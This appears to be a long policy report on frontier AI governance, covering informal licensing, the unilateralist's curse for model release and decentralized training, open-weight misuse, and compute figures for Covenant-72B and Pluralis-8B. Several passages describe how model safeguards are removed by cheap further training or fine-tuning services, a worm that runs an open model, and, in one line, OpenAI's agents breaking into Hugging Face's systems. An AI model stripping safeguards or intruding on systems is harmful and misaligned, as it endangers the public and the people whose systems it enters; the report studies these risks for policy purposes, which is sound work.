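*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that government review of new models has amounted to licensing since the June order against Anthropic. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 widely. In early August, officials reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn this practice into law.

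The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or approve a model from a company his family had invested in while holding back a competitor's. It has no evidence that either has happened. But an unpublished process favors companies with good connections in Washington more than a published threshold does, because a startup can calculate whether it has reached 10²⁶ FLOP but cannot check whether it meets an unpublished standard.

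### The September 2026 commitment

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has four points, centered on internal controls and independent audits. The commitment is "morally binding", meaning the companies have no legal duty to keep it.

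Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, calls the agreement self-regulation with the president's endorsement. Outside auditors are supposed to report to an independent committee, but Mark Zuckerberg explained that this committee would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks the agreement. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has since put some pressure on frontier developers by giving them until December 31 to hire their auditors.

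The agreement creates no legal barrier for small developers, because they did not sign it. It does help large developers answer demands for binding rules. A compulsory license would have been more useful to a company that wanted to exclude competitors.

That could change if customers or governments treat the labs' standards as compulsory. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would decide how labs should report incidents. If insurers, hospitals or government buyers then required the authority's approval, three of the largest developers would have helped set the terms on which their competitors could sell, and no legislature would have decided which companies were small enough to be exempt.

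## Whether open participation spreads dangerous capability

Compute thresholds exempt small developers on the assumption that their models pose little danger. If that stops being true, many independent groups could each decide to build or release a dangerous model. Some might be malicious, but even if all of them meant well, the unilateralist's curse predicts too many harmful decisions, because any group that underestimates the danger can act alone.

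### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who could each carry out the same act. Each wants to go ahead only if the act would do more good than harm, and each estimates its value with some random error. Since one person is enough, the act goes ahead if the most optimistic person thinks it would do more good than harm. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

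If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act worthwhile, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the act's true value is −1, and each person's error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person goes ahead only if their error is greater than +1. The act therefore happens 16% of the time with one person, 58% with five and 97% with twenty, even though the people in the larger groups are no more reckless or biased than the person acting alone.

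People who would cause harm deliberately, like those in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, would add to this risk. But groups that rely on the same safety tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so the risk grows more slowly with the number of groups than the formula implies.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that people share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not be possible if they don't know who else could act, or if the evidence is itself the dangerous secret.

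Another remedy works without communication. Each person should assume that they are the most optimistic member of the group, because their decision to go ahead only matters if everyone else has decided against it. They should therefore require a higher estimate of the act's value before going ahead. In one of the paper's examples, four people should each go ahead only if their estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. If the act's true value is −1, this reduces the chance that someone goes ahead from about 50% to 9%.

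People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws or holding a vote. With five people, a majority vote reduces the chance of the harmful act from 58% to 3%. National laws help less with AI models, because once one country allows a developer to release a model, people everywhere can download it. Bostrom and colleagues recognize that if everyone defers to national law, the most permissive country decides.

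Bostrom and colleagues also consider an objection that decentralists could use. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most of the other officials with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful defiance better than failures, and that a vote could include outsiders. The second reply matters for AI because the staff of a captured institution might all agree to keep its abuses secret.

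### Releasing a model and training one together

The curse applies most directly to releasing a model, because anyone who holds the weights can publish them. In the example, if five labs have equally dangerous models and each judges independently whether to release, there is a 58% chance that at least one does.

Pooled training is different because one enthusiast cannot do it alone. Suppose 20 groups have similar amounts of compute, and a training run needs ten. If each group has a 16% chance of misjudging a harmful project, the chance that ten or more make that mistake and join is only about 0.04%. If the run needs just five groups, the chance is 20%, slightly higher than the 16% for a single developer. Pooled training can be safer than training by one company, but only if it needs a large share of the possible contributors.

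A permissionless network can recruit worldwide. Out of 1,000 potential contributors, about 159 would misjudge the project on average. A run that needed 100 contributors would almost certainly go ahead, but one that needed 200 almost certainly would not. Cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce the number needed, so this protection could disappear quickly.

Contributors are also unlikely to judge independently. They read the same project documents and can see who else is joining. If half the variance in their errors comes from a mistake they all share, the chance that at least ten of the 20 groups join rises from 0.04% to about 10%. Shared mistakes make release less likely. If 20 groups each hold the weights, the chance that at least one publishes them falls from 97% to about 65%.

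Long wants to pay contributors with a share of the model, so some may join without considering whether the model is safe. A large data center owner could also supply most of the compute, which would leave few people whose refusal could stop the training run.

The risk also depends on who has the weights after training. In the kind of training used for INTELLECT-1, every site has a complete copy of the model, so even if a run needs ten groups, any one of them could release the result. Long's design avoids this by never giving anyone the full weights, but it would also prevent the open release that many other supporters of decentralized AI want.

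### When one refusal is enough

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If an act needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic person decides, and the group blocks too many good acts. For example, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the others support.

The table compares four ways of deciding, using the same errors as before. The harmful act has a true value of −1 and the beneficial act a true value of +1.

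| Who decides | Harmful act goes ahead | Beneficial act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |

Some forms of compute oversight would require several parties to approve a risky training run. That would make a dangerous run much less likely, but if each party had a veto, any one of them could also block a valuable medical model or a tool for defending computers. A majority vote is less likely than a single controller to approve a dangerous run or block a useful one, as long as the voters make different mistakes.

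Shutting down a dangerous model can also be a beneficial act that a minority blocks, which is one way to understand Long's No-Off Problem.

### Cyberattacks and other misuse

People already use open-weight models to cause harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have also altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. The developer of a closed model can monitor users, block them and withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The developer of an open model can't do any of this with copies that people have already downloaded.

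Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24, 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed lower costs for attackers largely to the wide availability of automated hacking tools, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers sell unauthorized access to models that run on a company's own servers, so closed models also contribute to the problem. The finding doesn't separate open models from resellers, so it cannot show how many attacks would have failed without open models.

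The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This matters because many organizations neglect basic security and had been safe only because nobody had taken the time to attack them.

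Future attacks may be harder to stop. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have built a prototype computer worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it infects, so no AI company could cut off its access to the model.

### The biology trial

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that model how scientists produce a virus. The staff assessing their work did not know which group each participant was in.

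Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but people in the AI group tended to get further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

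So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also tested novices, who may benefit less from AI than trained biologists do.

The trial used closed models, but without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so it is a reasonable guide to what an open model of similar ability would offer. Open models lag the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The trial took place in mid-2025, so comparable open models are probably available to download by now. The results are mildly reassuring about those models, but not about the much stronger ones that may be openly available next year.

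### How well safeguards survive

Developers usually test the model they release, but an attacker can train it further. To account for this, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as possible before its release (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing.

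Wallace and colleagues' altered version of gpt-oss refused almost no harmful requests, but it performed worse overall in biology and cybersecurity than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. On a set of external biology tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open model already available. R1 had not been given the same extra training, so gpt-oss's real advantage may have been smaller. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, though the company was judging its own product.

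Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters. This did not reduce the models' general abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can undo most safeguards that developers add after training. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

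*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also finds that filtering resists tampering better than an advanced method for removing an ability from a trained model. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed up to 13 times as much data to restore the ability after filtering as after removal.

Ten thousand training steps are cheap to run. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. They also trained their own biology models, of up to 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins. Filtering out this data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their performance on other tasks. Training the filtered models on the missing data then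 restored the lost performance, for about $80 in the case of the largest model.

Those prices assume that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to train a model, so filtering may still stop many amateurs. Compute oversight would add almost no protection, because restoring the largest model took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about four million times less than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in American laws. A regulator can intervene before a company releases a model, or when someone runs many copies in a data center, but it cannot realistically watch for training runs that cost $80.

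### The marginal-risk reply

Supporters of open models argue that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. Stopping a release achieves little if attackers have an equally good alternative. Anthropic's own tests after the June 2026 order support this argument by showing that an openly available Chinese model could write the same exploit code as Fable 5.

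*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that restricting open models would leave a similar weakness in closed ones. Many companies let customers train a closed model on their own examples. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's version of this service to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. But closed models are easier to protect than open ones, because a company can screen customers' training data, close their accounts or end the service.

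Kryś and colleagues want governments to apply the marginal-risk test to decentralized training as well. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve in time.

Comparing each new open model with the best one already available can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each model scores 3 points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous abilities, each release looks harmless by comparison, but ten of them raise the score by 30 points. Regulators could avoid this by also setting a fixed limit on dangerous abilities, whatever other models can do.

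The evidence supports the marginal-risk reply for the releases researchers have examined closely, such as gpt-oss. The reply is less convincing for open models as a whole, because they appear to have made some cyberattacks cheaper, and because each new release is compared with existing models that include earlier open releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models so far but warns against treating this as evidence of safety, since nobody systematically checks for dangerous abilities before release.

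### Defenders' need for access

Defenders also need capable models. A hospital that Anthropic leaves off its list of Mythos partners could use an open model to check its own software for flaws without sending confidential code to another company. Researchers can study an open model's inner workings. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

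AI has already helped defenders find flaws. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

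Even with equal access, attackers and defenders do not benefit equally. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. An attacker can let an AI agent try thousands of approaches and ignore the failures, but a hospital cannot let one experiment on systems that patients depend on. An NCSC official expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defenses are not yet reliable enough.

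There is good evidence that defenders need access to strong models, but that doesn't mean everyone should have the weights. Companies could give verified defenders early access, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Open models have a clearer advantage for defenders who cannot trust the company or government that controls access.

### The danger of one controller's error

Decentralists can also use the curse to argue against central control. In the example, a single controller misjudges a harmful act 16% of the time, and the mistake affects everyone. The controller also blocks 16% of beneficial acts, whereas five independent developers would almost never all reject one. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let an evaluation continue after a security alert shows how one organization's judgment can fail. The government's order against Anthropic that month may have been the opposite mistake.

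This is a strong argument against giving one lab or official sole control, but a weak one for letting anyone act alone. In the example, a majority of five makes far fewer mistakes than one controller and allows far fewer harmful acts than five people acting freely. A vote only works if the losing side cannot go ahead anyway, so the group would have to keep the weights where no single member could copy them. That rules out open release and training methods that leave every contributor with a full copy.

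Decentralized training has contributed little to the danger so far. In 2025, models trained this way performed worse on standard tests than others of similar size, so an attacker would have done better to download an open model from a large company. Kryś and colleagues think this could change if those companies stopped releasing their models' weights. Decentralized networks might then become one of the main ways to get a capable model that nobody supervises.

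## How much compute decentralized training can gather

How dangerous decentralized networks are and how well they can check the leading labs both depend on how much compute they can gather. Two training runs from 2026 provide the best evidence. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March, is the larger, while Pluralis-8B, which ended in June, used cheaper machines. According to the papers on these runs, both networks were smaller and less independent than some supporters say.

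### Covenant-72B

The startup Covenant AI organized the training of a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant trained a full copy of the model for 20 minutes at a time, then shared the changes. Compression made these updates more than 146 times smaller, so each exchange took only 70 seconds over ordinary internet connections. The chips spent about 94.5% of their time training. The figure for INTELLECT-1, trained in 2024, was 82%, even though that model was only a seventh as large.

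Participants could join without approval, but each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data center chips. A program called a validator tested their updates on small samples of text and chose which to use. It gave a negative score to participants whose updates helped more with random text than with the text they were assigned, since they might have copied someone else's work. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. At least 70 took part over the run, but each round used updates from an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20. The average works out to about 135 chips at a time if each participant had the minimum.

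Covenant-72B was about as good as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and the 65-billion-parameter K2, both of which were trained in conventional data centers. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for K2, but did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Its lead on MMLU depended on a short final phase of training on better data, which raised its score from 62.5%. The three models were trained on different data, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of decentralization, but they do show that a decentralized network can produce a competent model of this size.

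### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research, where Long works, tested a version of his Protocol Learning proposal by training a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was divided into seven consecutive stages. Each machine held only one stage, so a contributor could take part with a single graphics card, usually a consumer one. Contributors still needed at least 80 gigabytes of RAM and a fast connection, which rules out most home computers.

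Pluralis's run drew more volunteers than the network could coordinate. Over 40 days, 330 machines belonging to 176 operators took part, but Pluralis allowed only about 60 at once to keep the network stable. Two-thirds of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join never got in, mostly because the run was full.

The model learned almost as well as one that Pluralis trained on a central cluster for comparison. The comparison run used the same compression and stopped less than halfway through, so it shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much harm the compression did. For each unit of rated computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100 chips would have.

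Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized." Pluralis operated 44 machines, including every machine that held the first or last stage, and its machines also averaged everyone's weights. A company server decided who could join and issued credentials that expired, so Pluralis could remove a participant by refusing to renew their credentials. The paper calls the run permissionless, but a network in which a company decides who can join does not meet the usual definition.

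Pluralis's machines at the first and last stages alone accounted for 30% of the network's rated computing power. If its other 20 machines were equally powerful, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the total. It could also have assembled the whole model, because it had machines at every stage and saved copies of their work. The paper's claim that no single party ever has the full weights was therefore true only of the contributors.

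### Claims about the two runs

Pluralis-8B used about 100 machines at a time, and the company kept its own in a data center. The Covenant-72B paper does not say where participants kept their machines, but servers with eight B200s are built for data centers. *ImportAI 449* presents Covenant-72B as a challenge to the political economy of AI. Brukhman goes further in Fair Observer, incorrectly writing that Pluralis-8B ran on "thousands" of graphics chips and that both runs took place entirely outside corporate data centers.

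These differences affect how well a network could resist a government. Officials could find the owners of 20 expensive servers much more easily than the owners of the millions of laptops and phones Brukhman has in mind. Officials could also have stopped Pluralis-8B with an order to one company.

### The distance to the frontier

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. For Pluralis-8B, the formula gives about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP (6 × 8.6 billion parameters × 500 billion tokens). Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, which is higher partly because the formula leaves out some operations.

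Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Run | Machines | Estimated compute | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100s in total | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 8,300 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 times as much |
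| Pluralis-8B (2026) | About 60 contributor machines at a time and 44 company machines | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 19,000 times as much |

Covenant-72B trained for about 6,190 rounds of roughly 21 minutes each, or 91 days. At that speed, the network would have needed about 260 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

The real gap is probably larger now, because labs rarely publish their training compute and frontier training runs have kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in these runs grows about fivefold a year. If that rate held after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

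A single donor can also provide more compute than these networks have gathered. The foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife donated the compute for Marin, an open model with 23 billion parameters active at a time. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a plan to train it on 18 trillion tokens, which would take about five times as much compute as training Covenant-72B did. The run needs only 11 racks of Nvidia chips for about three months, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).

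### Whether the gap will close

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. In December 2025, frontier runs used about 1,000 times as much compute, so decentralized runs would catch up in about five years. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000 times. A gap of 5,000 times would take just over six years to close.

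Epoch AI doubts that the networks can keep growing this fast, and recent runs support this. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, the same rate as the frontier, so the gap did not shrink. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the 20-fold average includes early years when projects were tiny and easy to scale up.

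Epoch AI estimates how large the networks could become by comparing them with Folding@home and Bitcoin. By its count, Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about twice Long's figure. In 100 days, a network that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly enough to train GPT-4. The largest data center at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

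Bitcoin suggests a much higher limit. Epoch AI values the network's equipment and infrastructure at about $30 billion, enough to build a one-gigawatt AI data center that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4. But miners invested this money because Bitcoin pays them in a currency they can sell immediately. A share in an unfinished model is a riskier reward, and nobody has shown that it could attract similar sums.

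On these comparisons, decentralized runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their size in late 2025. Epoch AI says this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate, but that seems to be a mistake. At the current rate of 20-fold a year, they would reach 50 times that size in 1.3 years and 5,000 times in 2.8. Three to six years would be right for fourfold growth a year, which is the rate at which the gap is shrinking.

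The correction makes it harder for the networks to catch up. If frontier runs grew fivefold a year, they would be almost 100 times larger after 2.8 years. A decentralized network that started 1,000 times behind and grew 5,000-fold in that time would reach Bitcoin's scale but still be about 20 times behind.

The world has enough chips for a much larger network. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, and the largest data center had less than 2% of them. But five companies own most of this compute, and a network would have to compete with other customers for spare chips, which owners can rent to the highest bidder. The leading labs may also take a growing share, since Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to grow faster than the world total in 2026.

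### Why more machines bring smaller gains

Adding machines to a network increases its raw compute by more than it improves the model, partly because separately trained copies drift apart. Epoch AI cites experiments in which training eight copies instead of one required 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 copies would require about six times as much compute as a single cluster. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, but it shows how a network could match a lab's compute and still produce a weaker model.

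Pluralis faced a similar problem even though each of its machines held only part of the model, because several machines held copies of each stage and those copies could drift apart. The last stage was the slowest and limited the speed of the whole network, but Pluralis did not add machines to it because it expected the extra drift to outweigh the gain in speed. In smaller experiments, learning slowed substantially when fewer than about 85% of participants completed each exchange. Coordination also slowed after outside contributors joined, with lookups in the network's shared directory initially taking nine to ten times as long.

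Slow internet connections are less of a problem for larger models. Doubling the width of a model split into stages doubles the data that passes between them but quadruples the calculation within each stage, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI concludes that slow connections will not prevent much larger training runs in the near future, and that gathering enough compute is the harder problem.

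### Why companies with data centers use them

A company that can afford a data center gains little from training over the public internet. At the efficiency Pluralis achieved, it would need about 1.6 times as much rated computing power to process text at the same speed. It would also have to check strangers' work and would lose control of the weights if participants held full copies. Google DeepMind and Meta do study decentralized training methods, but partly to use older chips and cope with equipment failures in their own systems.

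A contributor with an idle graphics card has already paid for it, so the main added expense of inefficient training is electricity. Decentralized training can therefore make sense for people who could not finance a data center, even if it would be wasteful for a company that could.

Prime Intellect's later models show both sides of this choice. For INTELLECT-2, the company used reinforcement learning to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 nodes generated attempts at tasks, while a separate group of machines used the results to update the model. The nodes needed little communication because they could use a version of the model that was several updates old. They used about four times as much compute as the machines doing the updates, so most of the work suited a scattered network.

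The number of machines in a network can be a poor guide to how widely it spreads power. Thousands of machines would offer little protection against a central decision if only a few people owned them. Import AI counted 18 distinct contributors to INTELLECT-2 while it was training.

Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3 on a central cluster, although this run also relied on reinforcement learning, the kind of training that suits decentralized networks best. The company promotes decentralized training, so its choice of a central cluster for a larger project means the alternative was probably still slower or harder to manage. This does not prove that a decentralized version would have failed, and Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs, though no one has completed one yet. INTELLECT-3 is evidence that a smaller company can train a useful model,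 but not that many small owners can do so together.

### A minimum level of capability

A decentralized network that never catches up with the major labs could still guarantee a minimum level of capability, because people could use its models even if every major lab refused them service. Judging by Covenant-72B, that minimum is near the level of a good open model from 2023. It should rise as networks grow and developers learn to get more from the same compute.

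Such a floor would help customers who lose access to a lab's model, but not people facing a lab or government with a far stronger one. For now, it also adds little because companies release better open-weight models. If those releases stopped, the existing models would gradually become outdated, and people would need another source of new ones.

A decentralized training run can still depend on a single company. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged every update through storage provided by Cloudflare, an American internet company, so a government order to Cloudflare could have interrupted the run. But every participant had a full copy of the model, so a group of them could have resumed training with a different storage provider.

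Pluralis-8B's contributors could not have done this. None of them held the first or last stage, and without Pluralis they would have had only pieces of the model. Withholding the full weights from contributors, as Long proposes, protects their investment but makes it harder for them to save the model if the organizer disappears.

Epoch AI points out that a higher floor would also put more capable models beyond the reach of rules that depend on finding large data centers. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute set by the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and about a two-hundredth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. If the largest decentralized runs grew 20-fold a year from March 2026, one would pass the American threshold around the end of 2027. At the slower pace between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, one would pass it around mid-2029.

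## Whether open-weight models are the stronger counterweight

Companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai, both Chinese, already provide an alternative to the leading labs by training models in ordinary data centers and publishing the weights. Decentralized training has added little so far. Covenant-72B, which was trained that way, is about as good as an open model from 2023, while the best open-weight models trail the leading labs' public models by months.

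### The gap in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Most other measurements from 2026 found a longer lag. Epoch AI (2026) used an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* lists results on narrower tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) both cover hacking skills. CAISI (2026), from the US Commerce Department's testing center, covers five subject areas. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

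| Test | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks, January to May | Best available each day | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Five subject areas, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity index, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
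| Furniture assembly from photos, September | Open models | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks, September | Open models | 4.4 months | Mozilla |

Some of the variation comes from how strict the tests are. In Epoch AI's index, an open model has caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical comparisons. Requiring it to have the higher estimated score raises the average lag to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

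It is not clear that the gap is closing. Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 was slightly higher than its three-month average for 2023 to October 2025, but AISI's estimate for cybersecurity used to be 6 to 10 months. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), written in June, used a trend line through a single benchmark to project that the gap would reach zero on December 3, 2026, though the company warned that one benchmark was not the whole picture. On that day, Raschka found a gap of 93 days.

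Open developers have stayed this close with much less compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released about six months later, yet the two score about the same on Epoch's index. The estimates are rough, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Later developers can use better methods and train on a closed model's answers. Labs can restrict training on their models' answers, and Anthropic gave this practice as one reason for barring Chinese-owned companies.

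### Checking the claims for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.4

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and has since released its weights (The Decoder, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claimed "frontier-level performance" but conceded that the model trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Brukhman wrote in Fair Observer that K3 had beaten both on key benchmarks, but he did not mention that it trailed them overall. By The Decoder's count, K3 came first in only about 7 of Moonshot's 35 tests, and Moonshot did not run all 35 under the same conditions.

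Independent tests support Moonshot's general claim more strongly than any claim about hacking. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57 on its index, level with the closed models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price. But K3 did much worse in UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Given 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

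The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A hospital checking its own network might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model that refused the request.

Outsiders have less evidence about GLM-5.4, which Z.ai launched on November 23. The company says this 750-billion-parameter model performs like one with two to three trillion, but 송 (2026) reports in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* that Z.ai published figures only for a 30-billion-parameter model. GLM-5.4 runs some of its layers several times for each piece of text, which adds calculation without adding parameters. If that works as well as Z.ai says, people could run a strong model with about a third of the memory it would otherwise need.

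Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 without its weights and promised to release them after "necessary safety hardening" (Willison, *GLM-5.4*, 2026). On December 2 the company opened the model to developers through its own service at the previous model's price (IT之家, *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*, 2026). Until Z.ai releases the weights, customers have another supplier but cannot keep their own copy of the model.

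### How an exit option limits a lab

Open weights limit what a lab can charge, even if its customers never leave. Suppose a company pays a lab $100,000 a year. An open model would do the same work for $60,000, but its extra mistakes would cost $30,000 and switching would cost $20,000. The company will stay until the lab's bill passes $110,000. If a better open model cuts the cost of mistakes to $10,000, the lab can charge at most $90,000. The limit holds only if the open model is good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year.

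A lab's rules also matter less to people who can use another model. Chinese-owned companies that Anthropic barred from Claude can run Kimi. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Attackers can also use open-weight models to avoid a lab's rules.

Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline would not erase existing copies of K3. AISI adds that the provider cannot change those copies either, so a business can build on the model without worrying that it will later behave differently.

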